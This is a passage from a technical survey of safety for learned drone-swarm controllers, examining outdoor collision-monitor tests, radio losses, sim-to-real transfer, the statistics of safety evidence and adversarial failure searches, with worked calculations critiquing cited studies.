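The test flights covered an area of 7,800 square metres, with all the drones at the same altitude. Partway through the mission, the ground station ordered every drone to the same point to imitate a faulty command from the swarm's controller. The drones headed for that point, their boxes grew and overlapped, and they braked.

Phillips and colleagues report that the drones detected all 140 forced conflicts, on average 3.2 seconds before the collision would have happened. Two drones flying head-on at 10 m/s, the top speed in these tests, would be 64 m apart at that point. If each can brake at 5 m/s², together they need 20 m to stop.

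It is less clear how many separate trials the 140 conflicts represent. The paper also gives 140 as its total number of individual drone flights, including six flights by the full swarm of eight. One order to converge sets off alarms on several drones at nearly the same moment, in the same wind and radio conditions. If the 140 conflicts include groups of alarms like these, they are weaker evidence than 140 independent encounters.

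Even so, the outdoor flights tested things that indoor experiments leave out. The drones had to rely on GPS, small onboard computers and low-power radios, whereas the small quadrotors that flew indoors with distilled policies depended on motion capture and a ground computer.

### Lost and late messages

In Tran and colleagues' simulation, a box sent by one drone took between 1 and 3 milliseconds to reach another. Outdoors, the average was 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, more than a hundred times as long. Each drone also received only about 60% of the messages it should have.

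The onboard computers had plenty of spare capacity. Phillips and colleagues calculate from their timings that one computer could check boxes from 3,968 drones within each half-second period. The collision checks took longer in the second round of flights, and the same formula gives about 630 drones with those times. Phillips and colleagues stress that the radio network would fail long before a swarm reached either size, because more drones would send more messages over the same channel.

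They call the loss rate "dangerously high" for a safety-critical system, and argue that repetition makes up for it. If each message has a 40% chance of being lost, the chance that five in a row all fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The chance that at least one arrives is therefore

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

The calculation is valid only if losses are independent. Radio losses often come in bursts, for instance when one drone's body blocks another's antenna or interference covers the whole area. Suppose a link works 60% of the time, but its outages last much longer than the 2 seconds it takes to send five messages. All five will then usually arrive or fail together, and the chance of getting through is close to 60%.

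The 40% is also an average. A link that loses 60% of its messages would deliver at least one of five only 92% of the time, even if the losses were independent. Phillips and colleagues measured how many messages were lost, but their argument also depends on how the losses cluster on each link.

The convergence test was an easy case in this respect because each of the eight drones had seven others heading for the same point, and a box from any one of them could make it brake. If losses were independent, the chance of missing all seven boxes in one round would be 0.4⁷, or about 0.2%. When only two drones are on a collision course, each depends on messages from the other.

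The monitor also cannot detect a conflict with a neighbour whose box it has not received, so the drone keeps flying. Engineers could instead make a drone brake when it has no current box from a teammate. A radio failure would then stop the team instead of leaving it unprotected, though with 40% of messages missing the drones might stop often.

### How often should the drones broadcast?

Phillips and colleagues derive a rule for choosing the interval between broadcasts so that five messages have time to arrive. Let T be the period that a box covers, τ the delay before a message arrives and P the interval between messages. When the first message arrives, the collision can be at most T − τ seconds away. The fifth message arrives four intervals later, so it comes just in time if

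T − τ − 4P = 0

which gives P = (T − τ)/4.

The paper prints the rule as P = (T + τ)/4. The plus sign must be a mistake, because it would let drones broadcast less often as their messages became slower. The slowest message in the second round of flights took 2.77 seconds. With T = 4 seconds, the printed rule allows up to 1.69 seconds between broadcasts, while the corrected rule, P = (T − τ)/4, allows at most 0.31 seconds. The drones broadcast every 0.5 seconds, which satisfies the printed rule but not the corrected one.

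Broadcasting every half second was adequate at typical delays. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the corrected rule allows up to 0.88 seconds between broadcasts. A half-second interval meets the rule as long as the delay is no more than 2 seconds, and in the first round of flights every message arrived within 1 second. In the second round, however, seven of the eight drones recorded a worst delay of more than 2 seconds. The 99% figure does not hold for messages that slow, even if losses are independent.

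The corrected rule is still too loose, because it lets the fifth message arrive at the moment of impact. A drone flying at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, so it has to start braking at least 1 second before it would hit a stationary neighbour. Allowing for that second, the interval for a typical delay falls to 0.63 seconds, which the drones met. For the slowest message, it falls to about 0.06 seconds, so every drone would have to broadcast about 17 times a second. That much traffic could make the losses and delays worse. Longer boxes would also give the drones more time, but they would overlap more often when there is no danger.

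### When the position is wrong or the other aircraft is silent

The boxes can rule out a collision only if the drones are inside them. If a GPS error exceeds the assumed 1.5 m, two drones can be on course to collide even though their boxes don't overlap. Phillips and colleagues based this limit on the largest GPS error they expected, and did not prove that errors stay below it. The drones also get their clock time from GPS, so a GPS fault could corrupt both a box's position and its expiry time.

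A team could instead set the margin from recorded errors. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a limit that future errors will exceed only with a stated probability. Suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that the margin will hold in at least 95% of future missions. The paper's formula then requires at least 59 recorded missions, and with exactly 59, the margin is the largest error in any of them.

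Robots in a team share measurements and react to one another, so their errors are related. Cherenson and Panagou therefore count a whole mission as one data point, however many robots take part. Six flights by a swarm of eight would count as six data points, far short of 59.

A new margin also changes how the robots move, which can change the errors. Cherenson and Panagou add an allowance for this. The allowance requires a limit on how much the errors can change with the margin. The guarantee also assumes that future missions resemble the recorded ones, so a margin based on flights in an open field would not carry over to a street where tall buildings block GPS signals.

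No margin protects against an aircraft that doesn't broadcast, because the others receive no box to check. The monitor would have to detect it with sensors and predict its path. Musau and colleagues predicted other cars' paths by assuming each would hold its speed and direction for the next second, but they assumed the monitor knew each car's position and velocity. They point out that another vehicle can swerve so suddenly that every available manoeuvre ends in a collision.

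Eliminating messages between robots would remove the radio problem but make the sensing problem harder. *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) presents a method in which robots exchange no information. The method assumes that every robot can measure the current state of all the others exactly and that the model of their motion has no error.

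### False alarms and the cost of braking

The boxes are deliberately too large, so some alarms will be false. The outdoor flight results do not include a false-alarm rate, and the planned mission contained no manoeuvres that should have caused an alarm.

Part of the excess comes from keeping messages short. In Tran and colleagues' version, each calculation produces hundreds of small boxes that follow the drone's path through time. This is too much to transmit, so the drone sends one large box that encloses them all but doesn't show when the drone will be in each place. If one drone passes through the middle of the crossing after half a second and another arrives a second later, both of their large boxes contain the middle and the alarm sounds.

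Larger error margins also cause more alarms. Musau and colleagues varied the uncertainty in their model of the car while the vision network drove and the car estimated its own position. The network was in control 77% of the time with no added uncertainty, 58% at 20% uncertainty, and under 2% at 45%. At 45%, the boxes were so large that the monitor almost always detected a possible collision, so the fallback controller did nearly all the driving and the network's training made little difference.

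Dense formations have the same problem. If the 1.5 m allowance applies in every direction, even a hovering drone has a box 3 m wide, and drones flying closer together than that would continuously set off one another's alarms. A moving drone needs much more room because at 10 m/s it covers 40 m in 4 seconds, which is nearly half the width of a square with the same area as the test area.

For a few quadrotors in an open field, an unnecessary stop wastes some time and battery. The five-drone crossing could end in deadlock, with every drone hovering short of the middle, and the all-clear would not determine which should go first. In a column, a drone that brakes hard becomes an obstacle for the one behind it. Phillips and colleagues suggest replacing the stop with a planner that finds new, non-conflicting paths, but they leave this to future work.

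Fixed-wing aircraft need forward speed to stay in the air, so they cannot stop to avoid a collision. Their fallback would have to be a turn or a climb. The monitor would also have to check that the escape path was clear and leave enough time to fly it.

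## Why can a controller that is safe in simulation fail on real robots?

Before their outdoor flights, Phillips and colleagues tested their collision check in a simulator that ran the same packaged software as the drones. The simulated radio delivered every message without delay, so the tests could not reveal the check's main weakness outdoors. This is an example of the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and on real robots.

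Learned controllers are especially vulnerable to this gap because training favours whatever scores well in the simulator, even if it works nowhere else. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy*, describe a policy that cuts a drone's thrust from maximum to zero in a single step. This may work in simulation but can make a real drone unstable. The researchers added a penalty for large changes between successive actions. Some fast flights failed when the penalty was too small, while too large a penalty made the drone less agile.

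### Motors and batteries

A simple simulated motor gives the same thrust for the same command throughout a flight. A real drone has less thrust available as its battery runs down and the voltage drops. The voltage drops further when the motors work hard, as they do in a sharp swerve.

In *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026) built both effects into a simulator for a 38-gram drone, then made 50 real flights around a circle at three speeds. At 3.84 m/s, a policy that received the battery voltage strayed from the circle by 7.2 cm, compared with 8.5 cm for a similar policy that didn't receive it.

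Even this simulator underestimated how far the drone would stray at 4.08 m/s, where the turn takes almost twice the thrust needed to hover. The real drone's motors also reached their limits more often than the simulated ones. The voltage was close to the prediction, so the battery model was probably not the cause. The researchers list several other possible causes.

Weak motors can lengthen stopping distance. If a weak battery cuts a drone's braking by a fifth, the drone needs 25% more room to stop, and a collision-avoidance barrier function based on the original braking will act too late.

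### Wind and downwash

Wind changes the distance between two drones when it pushes them unequally, as when a gust reaches one drone first. If the gust pushes that drone towards its neighbour at 1 m/s for half a second before the controller recovers, the pair loses 0.5 m of separation. *LEARN* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), whose policy flies teams of six small drones, lists strong wind among the conditions the policy may not handle.

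Drones also disturb the air around one another. Kiran, Ayanian and Breuer (2025), in *Influence of Static and Dynamic Downwash Interactions on Multi-Quadrotor Systems*, mounted two small quadrotors on force sensors, ran their motors at hover power and moved one above the other. When the upper drone was 13 cm directly overhead, the lower one's thrust fell to 65% of normal. In free flight, a drone that lost this much thrust would accelerate downwards at about 3.4 m/s² and drop about 7 cm in 0.2 seconds unless it added power.

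The lower drone's loss of thrust became negligible about 62 cm below the upper drone, or 10 to 12 cm to the side. The tilting force was strongest at a sideways offset of 6.5 cm, where the airstream hit the rotors on one side. The lower drone also had less thrust while the upper drone approached than while it retreated. A simulator that bases the force only on the drones' positions would miss this difference.

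A barrier function that measures distance equally in all directions does not account for the shape of the downwash. Two drones stacked 30 cm apart satisfy a 20 cm separation rule, but the lower one is well inside the upper one's downwash. Kiran and colleagues cite earlier flights that kept small quadrotors 60 cm apart vertically but only 24 cm apart horizontally. The five-drone crossing takes place at one height, but the problem would arise if one drone climbed over another to avoid it.

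### Noise and delay

Suppose two drones fly towards each other at 2 m/s each, closing at 4 m/s. If a measurement takes 100 milliseconds to produce a change in motion, the gap between them shrinks by 0.4 m before either reacts. A safety margin of 0.5 m would be reduced to 0.1 m.

Several smaller delays can add up to this much. *E2E-Fly* (2026) identifies motor response and communication as the main sources on its drones, and gives a motor time constant of 35 milliseconds, which is the time a motor needs to complete about 63% of a commanded change. Software can add more delay. In simulations for *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025), a low-level controller that tracked only the drone's desired orientation lagged by about 200 milliseconds. At a closing speed of 4 m/s, the gap to an obstacle would shrink by 0.8 m in that time. The lag became negligible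 when the controller also tracked the desired rotation rate. At the same closing speed, the gap would shrink by 2 m during a radio delay of half a second, which was typical of the flights by Phillips and colleagues.

Noise and lost messages can also undo what a policy learned. Choi, So and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning*, used DGPPO to train drones that carry a load on cables. They measured how many drones in simulated five-drone teams met every safety constraint throughout a run:

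| Test condition | Drones that met every constraint |
|---|---:|
| Normal | 76.2% |
| 2% of messages lost | 72.4% |
| 5% of messages lost | 61.4% |
| Typical error of 3 cm added to laser scanner readings | 71.4% |
| Typical error of 4.5 cm added to laser scanner readings | 52.6% |

Some of these violations were not collisions, because one constraint requires each drone to stay close to its place above the payload. Even so, an extra 1.5 cm of noise had a large effect. The drones that Phillips and colleagues flew outdoors lost about 40% of their messages.

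Slow-moving teams are less sensitive to outdated information. When Chiu and colleagues cut the rate at which eight simulated drones shared their positions from 50 times a second to 5, the proportion that arrived without a collision hardly changed. They attribute this to the drones' average speed, which was below 1 m/s. At 5 updates a second, two drones closing at 1 m/s get 0.2 m nearer between updates, compared with 0.8 m at 4 m/s.

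### Small computers

A simulator can pause while a network calculates its next action, but a real drone keeps moving. Phillips and colleagues had to abandon their first Python version of the collision check because it could not finish in time. In Chen and colleagues' flights, reducing the control rate from 100 to 50 commands a second doubled the average tracking error on a figure-eight path from 2.8 to 5.6 cm.

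Chiu and colleagues designed their policy around these limits. A single 168 MHz processor with 192 KB of working memory handles each drone's sensing, radio, planning and control. During training, the policy's inputs arrived at different rates, as they do on the drone. The drone's range sensors update 15 times a second, so at 2 m/s, the top speed in the tests, it flies 13 cm between updates. The narrowest gap a single drone flew through reliably was 20 cm wide, which left about 5 cm on each side.

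### Unfamiliar neighbours

In many training runs, every robot uses a copy of the same policy, so the policy learns to rely on neighbours reacting as it would. Real robots may differ in battery age, radio speed or software. Phillips and colleagues found that two of their eight identically built drones had worst-case message delays of 0.89 and 0.97 seconds in the first round of flights, while the others stayed near 0.6 seconds, and they did not find out why.

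Some experiments with real drones still simulate the neighbour. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test in which a real drone chased one that existed only on the ground computer. This avoided a collision, but the simulated target could not produce downwash or respond to wind.

Choi, So and colleagues went further by flying a team of five drones and a team of three in the same space, with each team carrying its own load. Each team treated the other's drones as moving obstacles, and the teams did not collide. But both teams used the same policy, so the test did not show how it would respond to drones using a different one. Chiu and colleagues warn that their policy may not be able to handle people and other unpredictable robots.

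### Measuring the robot and varying the simulator

System identification means measuring the real robot and correcting the simulator to match. Engineers might weigh a drone and run its motors on a test stand. Domain randomisation means varying properties such as mass or motor strength between simulated runs so that the policy learns to cope with a range of values.

Chen and colleagues compared the two on a small real drone flying a figure of eight. With four properties measured correctly and no randomisation, the drone was on average 2.8 cm from its intended path. The table shows this average, in centimetres, after they changed one property at a time in the training simulator.

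| Property | Wrong by 30% | Wrong by 30%, with ±30% randomisation | Correct, with ±30% randomisation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mass | Failed | Failed | 6.6 |
| Inertia (resistance to rotation) | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Motor response time | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Thrust coefficient | 10.7 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

Randomisation almost completely compensated for the wrong thrust coefficient, but it did not fix the policy trained with the wrong mass, even though the randomised range included the true mass. Randomising any well-measured property made performance worse. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend measuring what can be measured and randomising only sensitive properties that remain uncertain. Their results come from a single drone in a motion-capture laboratory, so the best mix of measurement and randomisation may differ for a team outdoors.

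Other researchers place more weight on randomisation. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) relies on randomisation and rapid adaptation during flight instead of extensive measurement. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) measures the simulator's accuracy by how much randomisation a policy needs for successful transfer, so a policy that needs very little is evidence of a good model.

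Randomising one property in simulation can prepare a controller for errors in several others. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* varies gravity between simulated runs, so the policy learns to correct its thrust from the drone's velocity. The same correction can compensate for motors that are weaker than expected, because the drone then sinks much as it would under stronger gravity.

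Training can randomise delay in the same way. *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) gave each simulated flight a fixed delay between 30 and 40 milliseconds and varied the thrust by up to 10% at every step. This prepares a policy for the ordinary lag of one drone, but not for a delay that jumps during a flight or for radio messages that take half a second.

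Randomisation can vary only what the simulator contains. Choi, So and colleagues trained their payload policy in two dimensions, with the cables modelled as springs. They varied the spring stiffness and the number of drones, but they could not vary downwash because the two-dimensional simulator did not include it. On the real drones, a separate controller held the altitude constant, which kept the drones close to the simulated conditions.

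Measurements are also limited because they describe the robot on the day of the test. Propellers wear, batteries age and operators attach new equipment. *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team* (2026) presents a way to correct a simple swarm simulator so that one calibration works for teams of different sizes. It tests how well policies transfer from the simple simulator to a more detailed one, so the comparison would miss errors that both simulators share.

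### Adding margin and training on real robots

Extra distance between robots can compensate for the remaining errors. At a closing speed of 4 m/s, adding 0.4 m to the required separation covers delays of up to 100 milliseconds. The slowest message that Phillips and colleagues recorded took 2.77 seconds, which would require a margin of 11 m. Five drones that far apart could not use a narrow crossing together, and larger margins also make deadlock more likely.

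A developer can instead fine-tune the policy by continuing its training on the real robots. The policy then learns from the actual motors, sensors and air, including effects that nobody thought to simulate. But it learns by trial and error, and on a real team the errors can be crashes. *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team* estimates how many crashes and how much flight time this would involve, using methods that train in the detailed simulator. It multiplies flight time by team size, so ten minutes of practice with eight drones counts as 80 drone-minutes.

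Fine-tuning also fits the policy to the drones and weather of the practice flights. It changes the network, so earlier tests and proofs apply to a controller that is no longer in use. Choi, So and colleagues deployed their policies without retraining, as did Chiu and colleagues.

### Transfer in the laboratory

Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers that proposed new methods for swarm control, verification or task management. The papers were tagged "multi-robot" or "swarm" and came from the last five years of four robotics and control conferences. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and 1%, or about three papers, tested more than three drones outdoors. The survey was not limited to learned controllers and left out journals, so it gives only a rough idea of how rarely researchers test learned swarms outdoors.

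Most flights take place under motion capture, where cameras around a room track every robot to within millimetres. *AttentionSwarm* (Tadevosyan, Serpiva and colleagues, 2025) used motion capture for two small drones that had to race or land near a moving obstacle. The table compares this setup with those of the payload flights and LEARN.

| | Payload transport | LEARN | AttentionSwarm |
|---|---|---|---|
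| Real drones | 3 to 6, plus a test with teams of 5 and 3 | 6 in the main test | 2 |
| Reported trials | 16 single-team scenarios | 6 obstacle layouts, number of runs not given | 15 racing runs |
| Sensing | State estimates from a central computer | Onboard range and motion sensors, neighbours' positions by radio | Motion capture |
| Decisions | Decentralised execution emulated | On each drone | Central control station |
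| Failures | 1 run stopped short of the goal | "Near zero" collision rates, no count | No separate count for real flights |

The payload flights in July 2026 used more drones than most earlier experiments with cable-suspended loads, which used two or three according to Choi, So and colleagues. Teams of three completed all ten scenarios, half of which had obstacles in the direct path. Teams of four, five and six each tried one easy and one hard scenario. The only failure was a six-drone run in which the load stopped 0.5 m from its goal, outside the 0.3 m limit. Training had included no teams of six, but the researchers had also removed some obstacles to make room for the larger formation.

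These successes are not directly comparable with the 76.2% safety rate in simulation. A real run counted as a success if the load reached its goal, while a simulated drone had to satisfy every safety constraint throughout the run to count as safe. The real flights may have been safer, but the published results don't show this.

The AttentionSwarm results are harder to interpret. The abstract presents success rates of 100% and 95% as experimental results, but the main text says they come from simulated races with one and three obstacles. The 95% could not come from the 15 racing runs, because 14 successes would be 93% and 15 would be 100%. Tadevosyan and colleagues also report an 87% landing success rate, compared with 80% for an earlier method, but don't give the number of landings. If there were 15 with each method, the difference would be one landing. The abstract says that barrier functions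 "formally guarantee safety", but the method uses them as a penalty during training, which only discourages violations.

Failure counts can be more informative than a demonstration. In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026), a policy trained in simulation controlled a single drone in a task that depended on a cue and succeeded in 37 of 60 real episodes. In another task, a drone had to hit a ball into a target. It did so in 2 of 60 episodes and crashed after one of those hits.

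### Transfer with onboard sensing

Chiu and colleagues flew drones without most of the laboratory's support. The drones estimated their own movement from a downward-facing sensor and detected obstacles with four small range sensors. The range sensors covered only half the circle around each drone, and in the real tests the policy moved the drones only in directions the sensors covered. Six drones crossed 10 m obstacle courses in a warehouse and outdoors. In separate tests, four drones swapped places through gaps in a wall of obstacles.

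The simulator did not model how one drone appears to another's range sensors, so the software on the real drones replaces any reading affected by a neighbour with the maximum range of 2 m. The drones depend on their radios to avoid each other, even when a neighbour is directly in front of a sensor.

Chiu and colleagues' simulations also show why "near zero" is too vague. With eight simulated drones on a straight course, 97.5% of the drones arrived without a collision, but all eight did so in only 88% of runs. With 24 drones, 88% of the drones arrived without a collision, and all 24 did so in 16% of runs. When eight drones had to swap sides, all eight succeeded in 48% of runs. Without a count of real runs and collisions, no one can tell whether the real drones did better or worse.

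Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) removed the radio as well in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*. Their five drones flew indoors and outdoors without satellite positioning, using only onboard laser scanners and motion sensors. A leader followed stored waypoints using a conventional planner, while four followers used a learned policy to stay near their neighbours and avoid obstacles. The followers didn't know the destination or which drone was leading.

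The researchers withheld each follower's own position from its policy so that it could not learn behaviour tied to the coordinates of one training map. Because the robots don't exchange messages, radio delay cannot reduce the safety margin. But a follower can lose track of a neighbour hidden behind an obstacle, and the group's route still depends on a hand-written planner.

### Why the guarantee stays in the simulator

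A successful flight shows that the simulator was accurate enough for one policy to complete one task under that day's conditions. A flight under motion capture mainly tests the model of the drone's motion, while a flight with onboard sensing also tests whether the policy can work with the drone's own measurements. Neither shows that the assumptions behind a proof always hold, and a small number of flights can easily miss a rare failure.

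The barrier condition shows what carrying a guarantee across would require. Suppose a policy satisfies the condition exactly in the simulator's equations, but two real drones can close faster than those equations predict by up to d metres per second. The real drones then satisfy only

dh/dt + αh ≥ −d

so h can fall as low as −d/α, by the same reasoning as for a copied filter. With α = 2 per second and gusts that add at most 0.3 m/s to the closing speed, a margin of 0.15 m would be enough. The designer has to know that d never exceeds 0.3 m/s. A flight without a collision shows only that the disturbances were small enough that time.

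Choi, So and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for their payload teams. It assumes that every drone always stays within a known distance of its commanded position, and that the policy always meets constraints tightened to allow for that distance. In the real flights, the average tracking error stayed below 5.8 cm, but the theorem requires the maximum error. The second assumption is also doubtful, since about a quarter of the drones in the five-drone simulations broke at least one constraint.

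On the real drones, the researchers also multiplied the policy's commanded accelerations by 15, a factor they found by experiment. They did not retrain the network, but the drones followed different commands from those it was trained to output.

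## How much testing supports a claim that a swarm is safe?

A series of trials without a collision puts an upper limit on how often collisions happen. For the swarm tests described so far, that limit is at best 0.17% per run, and it is much higher for flights with real drones. Testers can learn more from the same effort if they search for failures instead of waiting for them, but most of these searches take place in simulation.

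### What a clean record establishes

Suppose that a swarm has a probability p of a collision on each mission and that the missions are independent. The chance of n missions in a row without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no collisions can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make this result less than 5% likely. The limit is the value at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

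p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper limit on a swarm's collision rate is about three divided by the number of missions flown, if none had a collision. After 300 such missions the limit is 1%, because a swarm with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing them all without a collision. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 missions are too few to show that.

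One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n when n is large. With few trials, the tester has to solve the exact equation, as for the 18 real flights in this table.

| Evidence | Trials | Failures | 95% upper limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forced conflicts outdoors (failure = missed conflict) | 140 | 0 | 2.1% |
| Distilled policies in simulation, all settings | 1,800 | 0 | 0.17% |
| Distilled policies in simulation, one setting | 300 | 0 | 1% |
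| Distilled policies on real drones | 18 | 1 | 24% |

The 0.17% limit applies to an even mix of six combinations of robot type and scene, two of which had only one robot. A claim about one combination, such as three acceleration-controlled robots among four obstacles, is based on 300 episodes and has a limit of 1%.

Small samples easily miss rare failures. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) proves that its controller avoids collisions, but the proof doesn't apply when noise leaves two drones too close together, so evidence of safety in those cases has to come from tests. If drones collided in one such run in 1,000, a test of 300 of these runs would have about a three in four chance of showing no collisions.

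### Rare failures and large teams

For continuous operation, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/T failures per hour after T hours without a failure. Supporting a claim of less than one failure per million hours therefore takes about three million failure-free hours. A hundred swarms flying day and night would need more than three years to accumulate that many hours.

Some proposed targets are much stricter. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) sets targets for search and rescue in a thinly populated area: less than one collision involving several drones per billion hours, and less than one uncontrolled crash of a single drone per ten million hours. Supporting the first target by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a collision, or more than 300 years with a thousand swarms flying continuously.

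The 1,800 simulated episodes in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* lasted at most 50 seconds each, so they cover no more than 25 hours. Twenty-five hours without a collision would put the upper limit on the collision rate at 0.12 per hour, or about one every eight hours. But every episode was set up to make the agents' paths cross, and an hour of ordinary flying would contain fewer close encounters.

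Larger teams need stronger evidence about each pair of drones. Twenty drones form 190 pairs, so if each pair has a 0.01% chance of colliding per mission, the union bound on the chance of any collision is 1.9%. Supporting the 0.01% figure takes 30,000 two-drone trials without a collision. Lowering the team's bound to 0.1% would require each pair to collide in fewer than one in 190,000 missions, which would take about 570,000 collision-free trials to support. Testing the whole team together would take 3,000 collision-free missions to support the same 0.1% bound, and those missions would also include encounters among three or more drones.

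### Trials that repeat one another

Robot tests often contain fewer independent trials than their totals suggest. The 1,800 episodes came from 18 trained policies, three for each combination of robot type and scene, and each policy flew 100 episodes. The episodes are good evidence about those 18 networks, but a developer who plans to train a new network for one of the combinations has only three earlier training runs as evidence. If all three passed, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on the share of training runs that would fail the same test is 63%.

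The layouts were also similar. In every scene with several robots, they started evenly spaced on a circle with their goals on the opposite side, and only the obstacles changed between episodes. More episodes of this kind would lower the calculated limit without showing how the robots handle a column or a merging stream of traffic.

Phillips and colleagues forced 140 outdoor conflicts, which may have come from as few as six swarm deployments. The upper limit on the rate of missed conflicts is 2.1% if every conflict was an independent trial, but 39% if all conflicts within a deployment succeeded or failed together, which would leave only six trials.

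The truth probably lies between these extremes. A standard correction for grouped data divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same group. With about 23 conflicts in each deployment, a correlation of 0.1 would make the 140 conflicts equivalent to about 43 independent ones, and the limit would be 7%. Phillips and colleagues do not report the correlation.

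Copying one policy into every robot creates a similar problem. Suppose each of five drones has a 1% chance of failing on a mission. If the failures are independent, all five fail together once in ten billion missions. If a tenth of each drone's failures come from a flaw that makes every copy fail at once, all five fail together about once in 1,000 missions. Tests on one drone can't distinguish these cases, because the drone fails 1% of the time in both.

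Shared surroundings have the same effect on fleet records. A hundred identical robots that each work 1,000 hours in one warehouse log 100,000 robot-hours, but all with the same floor plan and lighting. A weakness in the policy that appears only in a different building would not show up in any of those hours.

### When an update resets the count

Retraining produces a different network, which may fail where the old one succeeded. In one comparison in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, three-robot teams still had no collisions after the researchers reduced the sensing radius from 3 m to 2.5 m, but with sixteen robots, the share of episodes with a collision rose from 7% to 15.7%. A developer who repeated only the three-robot test would have missed this increase.

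Frequent updates can therefore keep a fleet from ever building up enough evidence. Suppose that 500 drones each fly 200 hours a month, or 100,000 hours in total. They would need 30 months without a failure to support a failure rate below one in a million hours. If the operator changes the policy every month and restarts the count, the lowest failure rate it can support for any version is about one in 33,000 hours. The count also restarts when engineers fix the cause of a crash, because the repaired version has no flight record.

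Evidence about unchanged parts, such as motors, radios or a safety filter, can still be useful, but the tester has to check that the update didn't affect those parts indirectly, for example by slowing the shared computer. Between two rounds of flights, Phillips and colleagues changed the program that controls the timing of their collision check, so their total of 140 combines two versions of the software.

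Showing that a new version is no worse than the old one also takes many trials. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* reports two tests of the same imitation-only policies with sixteen robots. Collisions occurred in six of 300 episodes (2%) in one test and two of 300 (0.7%) in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. Someone who saw those figures for an old and a new version might wrongly conclude that the update had made the swarm safer.

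### Searching for failures

Random trials mostly test easy situations. An adversarial search instead varies the starting positions, wind or other conditions to find those that cause trouble. One common method, a genetic algorithm, runs a batch of scenarios, keeps those in which the robots did worst, and combines and slightly alters them to make the next batch.

The choice of scenario can matter more than the number of trials. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* reports simulations in which a sideways approach used up most of the safety margin, while direct approaches used none of it. A tester could run thousands of direct approaches without discovering the problem.

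Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for coordination failures by comparing the agents' reward estimates. Each agent in their tests has a network that estimates the total future reward for each possible action. The agents share a reward, so their highest estimates for the same situation should be similar. If one agent's highest estimate is 100 points and another's is 20, they may be about to coordinate badly. The program calculates this gap for each proposed starting position and, to save computation, runs an episode only if the gap is unusually large.

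The clearest gain came in a game where one agent sees the target but cannot move, and has to direct another agent to it. The table compares random testing to the gap method combined with a genetic algorithm, for agents that had learned separately.

| Test method | Episodes run | Failures found | Failures per 100 episodes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5 |
| Genetic search with the gap method | 4,444 | 1,008 | 23 |

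Gross and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if its reward was in about the lowest 5% under random testing, so a failure did not necessarily involve a collision or even poor coordination. They compared average rewards across 25 repetitions of each test because episodes within a repetition aren't independent. But for the failure counts, they used a statistical test that treats every episode as independent, which makes those results look more certain than they are.

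The gap method had little effect in a coin-collecting game when the agents had learned separately, because the starting positions made little difference to the outcome. It also needs a separate reward estimate from each agent, but many robot teams train with a single shared critic, which leaves no disagreement between estimates to measure.

In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) tested two hand-written swarm controllers by searching for cases in which false position data for one simulated drone led other drones to collide. Their first tool succeeded 48.8% of the time on one controller and found nothing on the other. A second tool, which used a different search method, succeeded 60.2% of the time on one and 86.5% on the other. An engineer who had used only the first tool might have concluded that one controller was immune. An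 unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the tester knows how good the search is.

A search can also keep finding the same fault. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) reward their search for both the number and the variety of failures it finds. It found up to 83% more distinct failures than an earlier tool in a self-driving car and 40% more in a parking controller. They tested single agents, and a team would have many more combinations of positions and actions.

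None of these searches measures how often a swarm will fail in use. The rate of 23 failures per 100 episodes applies to the situations that the program selected, and real missions may seldom begin that way. A failure in simulation may also come from an error in the simulator, so engineers have to check whether the real robots behave the same way before they redesign the controller.

### Finding the most likely failure

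Almost any swarm will crash in a strong enough storm, so a search that ignores probability may return failures that will never happen. Adaptive stress testing accounts for probability by training an adversary, itself a reinforcement learning program, to control the disturbances. At each step of the five-drone crossing, the adversary might choose a gust, a position error or a lost message for each drone. It gains points as the drones get closer to a collision and loses them for choosing unlikely disturbances.

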